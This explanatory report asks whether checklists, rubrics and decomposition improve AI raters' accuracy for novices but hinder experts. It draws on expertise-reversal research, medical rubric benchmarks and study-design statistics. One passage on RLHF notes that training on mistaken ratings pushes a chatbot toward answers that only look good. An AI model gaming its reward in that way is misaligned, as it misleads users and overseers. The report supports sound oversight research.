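# Do Checklists, Rubrics and Decomposition Help Novice Raters and Hinder Experts?

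## What are structured oversight protocols, and who counts as a novice or an expert?

A structured oversight protocol is a fixed procedure that specifies what a person judging an AI system's output should examine, in what order, or what form the judgement should take. Checklists and scoring rubrics are the most familiar kinds. Schools and hospitals used both long before AI developers did, because people who judge without a set method overlook things and disagree with one another. But psychologists who study learning have found that support that helps beginners can hinder people who already know the subject, which they call the expertise reversal effect. If rating works like learning in this respect, the same protocol could make an untrained rater more accurate and a specialist less so.

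A rater is anyone who judges an output, such as an AI's answer, an essay, a translation or a diagnosis. Novices have less of the knowledge or practice that the task needs than experts do. This definition is loose, and studies apply it very differently.

### How human ratings shape AI models

Most chatbots are trained partly on human ratings. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes two or more answers to the same question and a rater picks the best. Developers collect many of these choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would pick. They then adjust the first model so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores. A later variant, direct preference optimisation, drops the reward model and trains the first model directly on the raters' choices.

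Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists three jobs for crowd workers: choosing between answers, evaluating safety, and adversarial testing, which means trying to provoke the model into bad behaviour. According to *A Framework for Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (2024), health care evaluations commonly use the Likert scale, which often has five or seven points running from bad to good. A single score of this kind for a whole answer is a holistic rating, as is a bare preference for one answer over another.

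All of this assumes that the rater can tell a good answer from a bad one. A reward model that learns from mistaken choices will predict the mistakes too, and training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that only look good. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 ordinary raters from the recruitment site Prolific, who could use the web, to judge the accuracy of single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The raters matched the reference labels 75.1% of the time, while an AI rater with a search engine matched them 87.7% of the time. A majority vote of several people raised the human figure to 80.6%. People did better than the AI on the 280 sentences (of 1,918) where it was least confident, by 71.3% to 60.5%, which is a decent argument for keeping them involved.

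Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge well unaided. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022) took up sandwiching, Ajeya Cotra's proposal for studying such methods. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than a specialist. Non-specialists then try to get reliable work from the model without help from specialists, who mark the result only at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no clinical training try to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature.

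### Four kinds of structure

Suppose an adult asks a chatbot what to take for a mild headache. The answer recommends water and rest, advises taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol in one dose, says that a sudden and severe headache needs urgent care, and cites a guideline. Most of this is sensible, but the dose is twice the usual maximum single dose for adults. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figure to illustrate a dosage error. A rater who gives the answer one overall mark may or may not notice the error.

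A checklist is a list of items to confirm. Here it might include "states when to seek urgent care", "gives a dose" and "the dose is safe". The third item helps only a rater who knows the safe dose or looks it up. A checklist directs the rater's attention, and it sets the order of the checks if the rater must take the items in sequence. It usually doesn't specify how much a failed item should count. Raters can work through a checklist while reading, or form a verdict first and use the list to check it. Some AI feedback has taken a similar form. In 2022, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind asked raters about violations of one rule at a time, such as a ban on offering financial advice, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026).

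With an analytic rubric, the rater scores each written criterion separately and a formula combines the scores. The headache answer might gain points for the urgent-care warning and lose points for an unsafe dose. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, works this way, with criteria written by physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied rubrics of this type to 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries. It used 41,180 criteria, of which 28,962 described content that a summary should show and 12,218 described content that it should avoid; the median summary had 12 criteria. The rubric fixes the standards and the arithmetic, so the rater decides only whether the text meets each criterion, but somebody still has to choose the weights. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a competing benchmark, objects that HealthBench's criteria carry weights "without a transparent rationale".

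A rubric can also leave out something important. Farrow and colleagues took AI answers to medical questions, inserted one error into each, and scored the original and altered versions against the same rubric. The most common result on all three benchmarks they tried was a tie. In their main example, a hundredfold overdose barely changed the score. AI models did the grading, so the results are evidence about what the criteria cover but not much evidence about human attention. A pharmacist scoring by hand would probably notice the overdose, but couldn't reflect it in the score if no criterion concerned the dose.

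By contrast, detailed criteria helped weaker graders. In a separate test with 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers, Farrow and colleagues compared a generic rubric with more specific ones. Under the generic rubric, success varied a good deal with the capability of the grading model. The gap narrowed as the rubric became more specific, because the criteria now contained the facts to check. If human raters respond as these models did, a detailed rubric would help most where the rater knows least, but that is a guess that needs testing on people.

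Decomposition splits one judgement into smaller ones that the rater answers separately and then combines. The headache answer becomes four claims: that rest and water help, that 2,000 mg is a suitable dose, that a sudden severe headache needs urgent care, and that the guideline supports the advice. Listing the dose separately makes it hard to overlook. If one of the four claims is false, the answer fails under a rule that requires every claim to be true, but scores three out of four if the rater averages. The rater must still find out whether each claim is true. This kind of decomposition is also weak at catching omissions, because a warning that the chatbot never gave produces no claim to check.

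Farrow and colleagues tried an automated version on 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties, excluding omissions. A program split each answer into claims and searched for evidence on each. It selected the planted error for checking in 88.7% of the pairs and found no supporting evidence for 87.5% of the errors it selected. It therefore caught a little over three quarters of the errors, none of which had changed the rubric score. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may have been right, but a person using the program would have many flags to check.

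The fourth kind is an AI assistant that supplies evidence or criticism, such as a note that the dose looks too high. The assistant that Jain and colleagues built splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim, and rates the claims and the whole sentence. Its designers can show a rater all of this or only some of it. A quotation from a dosing guide directs the rater's attention but leaves the verdict open, while an "inaccurate" label with a confidence figure gives the rater a verdict to accept or reject. Because this assistant has decomposition built into it, a change in raters' accuracy could come from the splitting, the evidence or the verdict, and researchers can only separate these effects by varying them one at a time in an experiment.

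### Three kinds of expertise

The pharmacist in the example has subject knowledge. Practice at rating is separate, and includes opening the cited source, keeping the same standard from the first answer to the fiftieth, and not giving marks for fluent prose. Familiarity with the protocol is narrower still. It means knowing how to score a half-met criterion on a particular form, or whether a three on its scale means "usable".

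People often have subject knowledge, general rating skill or familiarity with a particular form without having the other two. A pharmacist on their first day as a rater sees that a dose is wrong but may have no idea how severely to mark it. Someone who has rated chatbots for two years may have excellent rating habits and still need to look up paracetamol. A contractor who has used one rubric for a month works through it quickly, but has to learn a new form when the developer changes it, even though their subject knowledge and general rating skill are unchanged.

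Studies rarely separate raters by level of training. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical AI, used an "expert" pool of 135 physicians, made up of 80 residents (doctors still in specialist training), 49 attending physicians and six doctors in more senior posts. It compares two expert groups, and all the residents are in one of them, so the comparison is partly between junior and senior doctors. The 12 clinical reviewers whom Farrow and colleagues recruited included four medical students. A medical student and a senior consultant could easily respond to a checklist in different ways.

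The label "non-expert" is just as imprecise. Bowman and colleagues hired ten people through the data-labelling firm Surge AI, five for each of two question-answering tasks. Working without the model's help, one person on the first task scored 84% against 57% for the others, and one on the second scored 89% against 49%. Both also beat the model's best result. The researchers removed these two from the results because the design needs participants who lack something the model can supply. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it means the same hiring route produced both novices and people too capable to count as novices.

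AI developers have disagreed about what makes a good rater. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic chose their workers in 2022 mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues with the model. Unlike Ouyang and colleagues, who built an early instruction-following model at OpenAI, they did not filter workers by how well their ratings agreed.

### Agreement, accuracy and over-reliance

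Agreement is how closely raters match one another, and accuracy is how closely they match the correct answer. Two raters who both miss an overdose agree, but both are wrong. Agreement is much easier to measure because it needs no answer key, and many studies of rubrics report little else.

Raw agreement can overstate even consistency, because two people who guess will often agree if most items belong in one category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It equals observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) gives an example, again with AI graders. Two models from one family judged how serious various omissions from clinical notes were, with no written criteria. They agreed on 66% of items, but kappa was only 0.177, which implies that chance alone would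 have produced about 59% agreement. With a written rubric, two models from different families reached a kappa of 0.662. Both also graded more severely than either did without the rubric, but kappa doesn't measure whether the more severe grades were right.

Narrower questions tend to raise agreement. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared physicians with two AI systems in ten scenarios, each completed by two patient actors. Case-specific rubric items ranked the physicians and AI systems fairly consistently across the two actors (a rank correlation between 0.545 and 0.915, where 1 means an identical order). Some broad ratings, including how clearly the doctor explained things, had poor reliability. Clarity still belongs on the form because patients need it.

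Subject experts disagree even when they apply the same criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI answers met given criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Habitual strictness or leniency explained little of this, as differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and nearly all the rest was specific to the individual case. Physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers but split on borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the question more than doubled the odds of a split.

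This makes accuracy slightly awkward to define in practice. The paracetamol dose can be checked against a fact, but for many other criteria, studies treat a panel's majority view as the truth. Even the reference labels that Jain and colleagues used came from other, high-quality human raters. An expert who disagrees with such a standard may be mistaken, or may have seen something that the panel missed.

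Over-reliance means following an aid when it is wrong, and so doing worse than without it. Researchers therefore need to know how raters perform unaided, because a rater who accepts a false verdict on an answer they would have misjudged anyway does no worse than without the aid. A Google DeepMind researcher's talk, *Scalable Oversight*, explains why an average can conceal over-reliance. In an invented example, a rater working alone gets 70 of 100 answers right, and an assistant gets 80 right. With the assistant's help, the rater gets 78 right, made up of 72 of the 80 that the assistant got right and 6 of the 20 that it got wrong. The rater's overall score rises by eight, but their score on the 20 answers the assistant got wrong falls from about 14 to 6. The talk also describes the opposite fault, under-trust, in which raters reject good advice.

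### Crowd workers and specialists

AI developers now buy both novice and expert judgement on a large scale. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 and generated about 133 million exchanges. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026). *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (Bloomberg, 2025) describes Mercor and its rivals recruiting bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, some at hundreds of dollars an hour.

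Some of these specialists write the structure themselves. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Mercor's chief executive compares a poet who writes a rubric for a model's poems to an English professor preparing to grade essays. Whoever wrote the criteria knows the reasons behind them, but a crowd worker or second specialist who receives the finished form does not. Giving everyone the same form is cheap and lets a developer pool the scores. But if the form raises the crowd workers' accuracy and lowers the specialists', the pooled figure can look steady while the developer pays specialist rates for judgement that the form keeps specialists from using.

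## What is the expertise reversal effect, and does it apply to rating?

Evidence for the expertise reversal effect comes from research on teaching. In the 1990s, psychologists comparing ways to present technical lessons found that some methods lost their advantage as the same trainees learned more, and a few became less effective than a plainer lesson.

The effect reverses which lesson works better. People who know more usually still outscore beginners whichever lesson they get, as Slava Kalyuga, who ran many of the early experiments, explains in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* (2018). In rating, a reversal would mean that a pharmacist rates worse with a checklist than without it, not that a crowd worker with a checklist beats the pharmacist.

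### Working memory and redundant guidance

The usual explanation is cognitive load theory, which distinguishes two kinds of memory. Working memory holds whatever a person is currently thinking about and has room for only a few new items at once. Long-term memory has practically no limit and stores knowledge in organised structures called schemas. A whole schema can take up as little room in working memory as a single item. In Kalyuga's example, someone who knows that 25 × 4 is 100 can do 25 × 25 × 4 in their head fairly easily.

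People also use schemas to decide what to do next. A novice without the right schema tries things more or less at random, and this search uses up the working memory they need to learn from the attempt. A worked solution or a labelled diagram spares them the search. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) describes such guidance as a partial substitute for the missing schema.

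An expert who receives the same guidance has to check it against what they already know, which takes up working memory and teaches them nothing new. Kalyuga describes an experiment in which people read extracts from Shakespeare, with or without a modern English translation and notes between the lines. Novices understood more with the notes. Highly skilled readers of Shakespeare did better without them and found that the annotated version took more effort, because they couldn't help checking the notes against their own interpretations.

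The theory therefore predicts the most harm when experts can't skip guidance that covers what they already know, as with a rubric that requires a score in every box. A glossary at the back of a book should do less harm because experts can ignore it.

### The wiring-diagram experiments

The classic demonstration is Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller's *Levels of Expertise and Instructional Design* (1998). They taught trainees to read electrical wiring diagrams presented in different formats. One format placed short explanations inside the diagram, next to the parts they described, and another showed the diagram alone. They then tested the trainees on how the circuit worked, how to troubleshoot it and how to find faults. The researchers repeated the comparison as the trainees improved, giving everyone the same intensive training between stages.

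Kalyuga reports the results as effect sizes, which are the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. At the start, trainees with the embedded text were ahead by 1.67 on operation and troubleshooting and by 1.89 on fault-finding, both very large differences. Their advantage shrank after the first round of training. After more training, they were behind by 0.44 and 0.88 respectively, and trainees rated the diagram alone as easier to learn from.

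Because the study followed the same trainees over time, differences in age or schooling can't explain the change. But the samples were small, with 17 people in the first comparison and 30 in the last. If the 30 formed two equal groups, the 95% confidence interval around the 0.44 deficit would run from a deficit of about 1.2 to an advantage of about 0.3. Only the fault-finding result is clear evidence of harm by itself.

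Later experiments of the same design gave mixed results. Spoken explanations of engineering diagrams had an advantage of 1.18 at first and a disadvantage of 0.62 after training. When trainees wrote programs for relay circuits, the advantage of worked examples over problem-solving shrank from 0.90 to 0.23 after training but did not reverse.

### Overload or lost motivation?

Experts might also do worse with guidance because they resent it. Self-determination theory holds that people are more motivated when they feel competent, connected to others and in control of what they do. Guidance that makes a beginner feel competent can make an expert feel controlled. *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a Learning and the Brain commentary for teachers, offers this explanation alongside cognitive load.

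In *The expertise reversal effect* (2011), Rey and Buchwald tested the two explanations against each other. Their 104 students, with no experience of the subject, studied it for about half an hour. Extra text raised novices' scores and lowered experts', both for remembering the material and applying it to new problems. Differences in cognitive load explained the pattern better than differences in overall motivation. The two were hard to separate completely because one part of motivation, students' expectation of success, partly overlapped with a measure of load.

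Half an hour is probably too short for resentment to build up. In a study Kalyuga describes, Nückles and colleagues (2010) followed psychology students who kept learning journals for a semester. Prompts suggesting how to reflect on the material helped at first. By the second half of the semester they no longer helped, and students who still received them were less motivated and put in less effort than students without them. Contractors who fill in the same rubric for months are more like these students than like Rey and Buchwald's.

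The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An overloaded expert needs a shorter form, or one that hides the items they already know. An expert who dislikes being told how to work may need some say over the method, and could find even a short form irritating.

### How large is the effect, and how often does it reverse?

Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod (2025) conducted a meta-analysis of 60 studies, with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning and the Brain, learners with little prior knowledge did better with high support (an effect size of 0.505), while those with a lot of prior knowledge did better with low support (0.428). If scores follow a bell curve, the average novice with high support outscored about 69% of novices with low support, and the average knowledgeable learner with low support outscored about 67% of those with high support.

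The effect grew with level of education and was strongest in universities, although few studies covered primary schools. It was smaller in languages and the humanities than in other subjects. The difference between subjects matters for AI rating because much of that work is judging prose.

The pooled difference in effect between novices and knowledgeable learners is 0.93 in the meta-analysis, smaller than Kalyuga's often-cited earlier figure of 1.72. Kalyuga subtracted the effect for knowledgeable learners from the effect for novices in each study, then reported a "mid-range value", the midpoint between the smallest difference (0.45) and the largest (2.99). The median difference in his table is a little over 1.1.

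An average can also hide how rarely single experiments show a full reversal, in which support raises novices' scores and lowers experts'. Kalyuga more often found partial reversals, in which the effect of support clearly differed between the groups but was statistically significant in only one. The table gives some comparisons from his review. Positive figures mean the more supportive version did better.

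| Comparison | Less knowledgeable learners | More knowledgeable learners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definitions above difficult words, against a glossary at the end | 1.08 | −0.79 |
| Worked examples in geometry, against solving problems | 1.20 | −0.36 |
| Worked examples for a database program, against exploring it | 0.91 | −0.31 |
| Complex material broken into separate pieces at first, against all at once | 0.63 to 1.13 | −0.56 to 0.11 |
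| Text on animals and ecology with a structured overview, against no overview | 1.17 | 0.38 |
| Labelled simulation of a pump, against a labelled diagram | 0.92 | 0.41 |

In the last two rows, knowledgeable learners still benefited, but less than novices did. A negative figure doesn't prove harm. The database study, for example, had 15 knowledgeable learners, and Kalyuga reports no difference between the methods for them. The fourth row is the closest to decomposition, because learners met the elements of a problem separately before combining them. Novices gained a good deal, while the results for knowledgeable learners were around or below zero.

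The effect can also depend on how difficult the material is. Lee and colleagues (2006), also in Kalyuga's review, taught school pupils about gases using a simulation with or without pictures, such as a burner to represent temperature. When the lesson dealt with two quantities at a time, the pictures helped pupils who knew little science and hindered those who knew more, but when it dealt with three, the pictures helped everyone. A specialist might likewise find a checklist redundant when rating a short answer and useful when rating a long one.

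Some studies contradict the theory outright. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* cites research in which worked examples were particularly good for teaching mathematical argument to students who already knew more, perhaps because those students could tell which information mattered. In a milder case from Kalyuga's review, Seufert (2003) gave students help in connecting a scientific text to its pictures, and the weakest students couldn't use it because they lacked the basic concepts.

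### What carries over to rating?

In most of these experiments, people study with some form of support and then take a test of what they learned. Raters have the rubric in front of them the whole time they are rating, and nobody tests what they remember afterwards. This difference changes the prediction for novices and experts in different ways.

The benefit to novices should carry over to rating, and could well be larger, because the guidance only has to replace the missing knowledge for as long as the rating takes. A rater who reads the maximum dose on the form can catch an overdose even if they forget the figure by the next day.

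Guidance that would be redundant for experts in a lesson can be useful to them as a reminder when they rate. A pharmacist who knows the safe dose can still skim past an unsafe one, and being told to check the dose may prevent the slip. Comparing the guidance with their own knowledge may also do experts less harm in rating. In a lesson, it takes up working memory that they need for new material, whereas a rater who can work at their own pace may simply take longer. Researchers who record only accuracy would then miss the extra time, and researchers who impose a time limit might turn it into errors.

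There is less direct evidence on aided performance. *Visual Cue Interactions in AR-Guided Needle Insertion* (2026) tested augmented-reality cues while people guided a needle into a model made for practising biopsies. A cue showing the needle's path made novices more accurate and reduced how often they had to pull back, but any benefit to experts was less clear. A different cue, a window, cut experts' completion time by about 12% and roughly halved the number of times they pulled back. The paper suggests that experts used it as a quick check on their alignment. However, guiding a needle is very different from judging an essay.

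The reading experiments are closer to rating, because a rater also has to understand a text, and they suggest that the effect depends on the type of question. McNamara and colleagues (1996), whose work Kalyuga reviews, added explanations to a science text. Knowledgeable readers did better with the sparser version on questions that required inference or problem-solving, but the fuller version helped them too on questions about what the text said. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) found a similar split among 93 students learning statistics, with a reversal only when they had to apply what they had learned, not when they just had to remember it. Rey and Buchwald found a reversal on both kinds of test, so the split isn't dependable. If it does hold for rating, an item such as "mentions when to seek urgent care" should do experts little harm, and the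 risk would come from adding structure to harder questions, such as whether a treatment plan makes sense for the patient.

Conflict between an expert's knowledge and the guidance should also occur in rating. Kalyuga cites Richard Mayer's argument that new material can clash with what a learner already understands, and that reconciling the two takes effort. Rubrics can easily cause such a clash, for example by giving three points for a friendly tone and one for a correct dose. But a rubric with a missing criterion can also make an expert's scores worse without straining the expert, which has no equivalent in these lessons. So overload is only one possible cause when experts rate worse with a rubric.

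This research is hard to apply to specialists mainly because most of its "experts" were not specialists. Kalyuga uses the word to mean narrow knowledge of one type of task, as opposed to high-level professional expertise, and he notes in his 2007 review that by this definition a preschool child could be an expert at folding paper. The geometry study in the table divided high school students at the median pretest score. Some researchers assumed expertise from years of schooling alone. The statistics experiment created its "experts" by giving them an introductory text with added examples and illustrations. The skilled Shakespeare readers are an exception.

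These experts are more like a contractor who has scored several hundred answers to one type of question than a consultant physician on the first day of rating. The contractor knows the criteria by heart, so rereading them is redundant in the theory's sense. Much of the form is still new to the physician, so the research on learning supports only a weak prediction about the physician.

### Withdrawing support as people improve

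If support stops helping as people learn, teachers can withdraw it gradually. With worked examples, they leave out a little more of the solution each time, a technique called fading. The right speed depends on how much the student already knows. In a study of engineering freshmen by Reisslein (2005), which Kalyuga reviews, slow fading was better than fast fading by 1.30 for students who knew little about circuits, while fast fading was better by 0.47 for those who knew more.

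Kalyuga and Sweller tried to set the speed automatically. Their algebra tutorial for high school students showed each student a problem briefly and asked for the first step of the solution. A student who skips several steps probably has the schema already, while one who writes the most elementary step probably doesn't. In tests across several areas of mathematics, the method's results correlated with those of conventional tests at up to 0.92, and it took as little as a fifth of the time. The tutorial used these results to decide how much of each solution to show. Students improved more than a comparison group whose lessons didn't adapt, with an effect size of 0.46. The effect size was 0.55 for a second version that also took account of how difficult students found the tasks.

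Leaving the choice to the learner is riskier. In his review, Kalyuga found that giving students control over their instruction harmed learning more often than it helped, and he argues that students need to know enough about the task to choose well. Fading also worked in the journal-writing research, where Nückles and colleagues gradually removed prompts according to each student's performance. These students outperformed those who kept the prompts throughout.

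A developer could do something similar by slipping answers with known errors into a rater's queue, and removing a check from the form once the rater reliably catches that type of error without it. But students must eventually manage without support, while a rater can keep the checklist for good, so removing an item makes sense only if keeping it makes the rater less accurate, slower or resentful. Algebra problems also have correct first steps, whereas even physicians disagree on many questions about AI answers, so a developer would struggle to tell whether a rater who departs from the expected score still needs the check.

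## What result would show that structure helps novices and hinders experts?

The benefit of a protocol is a rater's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. To test whether a protocol helps novices and hinders experts, researchers have to measure this benefit in both groups, so they need judgements from novices and experts, both with and without the protocol. If everyone uses the protocol, researchers learn which group is more accurate but not whether the protocol helped either one. If only experts take part, a drop in their accuracy could mean that the protocol hinders novices too.

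The table shows four possible results, using invented percentages of correct judgements. The last column is the novices' benefit minus the experts', which statisticians call an interaction.

| Result | Novices, without → with | Experts, without → with | Difference in benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full reversal | 60 → 69 (+9) | 90 → 86 (−4) | 13 |
| Diminishing benefit | 60 → 69 (+9) | 90 → 93 (+3) | 6 |
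| No difference | 60 → 65 (+5) | 90 → 95 (+5) | 0 |
| Harm to novices only | 60 → 54 (−6) | 90 → 93 (+3) | −9 |

An interaction between structure and expertise doesn't by itself show that experts should work without the protocol. In the case where the protocol helps experts less than novices but still helps them, experts would lose three points by giving it up.

### How the same protocol can help novices and hurt experts

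A full reversal can appear even if the protocol affects everyone's thinking in the same way. Suppose it leads raters to correct a share *f* of the judgements they would have got wrong, and to spoil a share *h* of those they would have got right. A rater with unaided accuracy *a* then has 1 − *a* to correct and *a* to spoil, so:

benefit = (1 − *a*)*f* − *ah*

Suppose structure corrects 30% of every rater's mistakes (*f* = 0.30) and spoils 5% of their right answers (*h* = 0.05). A novice who would get 60 of 100 judgements right without structure corrects 12 of the 40 mistakes and spoils 3 of the 60 right answers, a gain of 9 points. An expert who would get 90 right corrects 3 of the 10 mistakes but spoils 4.5 of the 90 right answers, a loss of 1.5 points. The expert loses only because they have few mistakes to correct and many right answers to spoil.

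The benefit is zero when *a* equals *f*/(*f* + *h*), which is about 86% here. A rater at 60% gains if *f* is more than 1.5 times *h*, but a rater at 90% gains only if *f* is more than nine times *h*, which even a good protocol may not achieve.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, apply the same arithmetic to language models that reconsider their own answers. They took the distinction between keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones from *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024). If both rates stay constant, repeated rounds move accuracy towards *f*/(*f* + *h*) wherever it starts, so a model that starts above that level should get worse. In tests of eight models, predictions based on one round closely matched accuracy over five rounds. People's rates may be less stable, because people get tired and learn.

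### When the protocol affects experts differently

The expertise reversal effect is a stronger claim, that *f* or *h* itself depends on what the rater knows. Rival explanations predict different changes.

| Explanation | Predicted difference |
| --- | --- |
| Guidance supplies knowledge that novices lack | Higher *f* for novices |
| Redundant guidance overloads experts | Higher *h* for experts, especially under time pressure |
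| Experts resent being told how to work | Lower *f* and higher *h* for experts, growing over weeks of use |
| The rubric omits something that experts know | Higher *h* for experts, but only on answers where the omission matters |
| A checklist reminds raters of what they already know | Higher *f* for experts, because novices can't fix the error once they look at it |
| Raters trust an aid that is wrong | Higher *h* for novices, who are less able to spot the fault |

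Average accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations. An expert who is 90% accurate loses 1.5 percentage points if *f* is 0.30 and *h* is 0.05, but also if *f* is 0.03 and *h* is 0.02, even though the protocol changes very few judgements in the second case.

Researchers can estimate the two rates by asking raters for a verdict before they see the protocol and again afterwards. Studies of AI advice already do this. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), over-reliance means dropping a correct first answer after wrong advice, and "correct AI reliance" means dropping a wrong one after correct advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) contrasts this approach with an older view of over-reliance as failure to check the AI's decision. That view doesn't account for what the person would have decided alone.

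Asking raters for a first verdict has the drawback of turning a rubric meant for use while judging into a check afterwards. People also change some answers whenever they look again, so the comparison group needs to look again without the protocol.

Another test is to give experts answers that are harder to judge, so that their unaided accuracy falls to the novices' level. If that level is 70%, the rates in the worked example predict a gain of 5.5 points for both groups. If experts lose accuracy while equally accurate novices gain, the protocol must be affecting them differently. The test still isn't conclusive, because difficulty can change the effect of support. In the gas simulations that Lee and colleagues studied, the same pictures hindered knowledgeable pupils in an easier lesson and helped them in a harder one.

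### How many judgements does a study need?

An interaction is hard to detect because its estimate contains the random error of all four cells. Near 70% accuracy, the variance of a single right-or-wrong judgement is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. With *n* independent judgements per cell, the variance of the interaction is 4 × 0.21/*n*. For an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level, a real interaction must be about 2.8 times its standard error (the square root of that variance). A 5-point interaction therefore requires about 2,600 judgements per cell, or 10,500 in all. Detecting a 5-point benefit in one group alone takes about a quarter of that total.

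These figures assume that every judgement is independent, but judgements by the same rater tend to be similar. If each rater supplies *m* judgements and a share *r* of the variance lies between raters, the number of judgements needed grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. If accuracy varied as much between raters and each rater judged 50 answers, each cell would need about 5,700 judgements from 115 people, or 230 experts for the two expert cells.

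A study needs fewer raters if the same people rate with and without the protocol, because each rater serves as their own comparison. In simulations in *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction*, a mixed design of this kind raised statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, by 75%. But raters who have just used a checklist may remember its items when they rate without it.

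A reversal, where structure helps novices and hinders experts, is usually easier to detect than a benefit that only shrinks with expertise. *In Search of the Lost Interaction* (Schweizer and Köppel, 2025) estimates that, at typical effect sizes in psychology, a study with different people in each cell needs about 256 participants to detect a reversal, 1,024 to detect an effect that disappears in one group, and 5,575 to detect one that only shrinks. Andrew Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains why the number rises so steeply. If a treatment adds 25 points in one group and 15 in the other, detecting the difference takes 16 times as many people as detecting the average benefit. If it adds 40 and 0, both take the same number of people.

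Few studies are this large. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction* examined 159 recent psychology studies and found that their median power to detect an interaction of typical size was only 18%. A non-significant interaction in a small study is therefore weak evidence that both groups benefit equally. For example, *Finding and fixing mistakes* (Sibbald, De Bruin and van Merrienboer, 2014) tested a checklist for reading heart traces (ECGs) on 44 clinicians, eight of them experts, and found no significant interaction. Significant results from small studies are unreliable too. In Gelman's example with 10% power, the estimates that reach significance average more than three times the true effect. Schweizer and Köppel cite an analysis of replication projects in which 8 of 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of 90 other findings.

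Some researchers infer that novices and experts differ because the benefit is significant for novices but not for experts, without testing the interaction. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, lists this as one reason so many interaction studies seem to work. Suppose novices gain 5 points and experts gain 3, each with a standard error of 2. Only the novices' gain is significant, but the difference between the groups is 2 points with a standard error of 2.8, which could easily be due to chance.

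### Ceiling effects and the choice of scale

Experts who already score 95% can gain at most 5 points, while novices at 60% can gain 40. A protocol can therefore look less useful to experts just because they have little room to improve on the test. The bottom of the scale has a similar problem, since novices who are guessing on yes-or-no questions can't get much worse.

The difficulty also arises below the ceiling. A protocol that raises novices' accuracy from 60% to 70% raises their odds of being right from 3:2 to 7:3, a factor of 14/9. The same factor takes experts from 9:1 to 14:1, or from 90% to 93.3%. Novices therefore gain three times as many percentage points as experts, even though both groups' odds improve by the same factor. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) explain that researchers can make any interaction of this kind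 disappear by changing the scale, and found that experimental psychologists were mostly unaware of the problem.

Rescaling the scores without changing their order cannot remove a full reversal, because it cannot turn a fall into a rise. A full reversal is therefore better evidence than a diminishing benefit, although equal values of *f* and *h* could still have produced it.

Statistical tests don't reliably handle ceiling effects. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* (Šimkovic and Träuble, 2019) reports simulations in which ceiling and floor effects hid real interactions. The F-test, a standard test, sometimes misidentified interactions even without ceiling or floor effects. Converting scores to log-odds helped with some kinds of data. It is safer to pilot the material first and add harder answers until experts make a reasonable number of mistakes.

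Percentage correct can also mislead if a protocol simply makes raters harsher. They will reject more answers, good and bad, so their accuracy will rise if most of the test answers are bad and fall if most are good. *Discourse on measurement* (Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in research on police line-ups. Studies that used a poor measure favoured showing witnesses one person at a time, and a third of US police precincts had adopted this method by 2013. Later work overturned the finding by using signal detection theory, which separates people's ability to tell two things apart from their tendency to say yes.

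### Answer keys made with the same rubric

Measured accuracy also depends on the gold labels, the answers a study treats as correct. If experts used the rubric under test to produce these labels, raters who use the rubric will match them more often, even if it doesn't make them more accurate.

An answer key made with the rubric can make a loss look like a gain. Suppose an expert gets 90 of 100 verdicts right unaided, six of them because of a problem that the rubric omits. With the rubric, the expert gets those six wrong and scores 84. But a key made with the rubric contains the same six mistakes, so the expert scores 84 against it unaided and 90 with the rubric. A real loss of six points then appears as a gain of six. Novices who would have missed the problem anyway lose nothing by using the rubric, so this kind of key is especially likely to hide a result in which the rubric helps novices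 and hinders experts.

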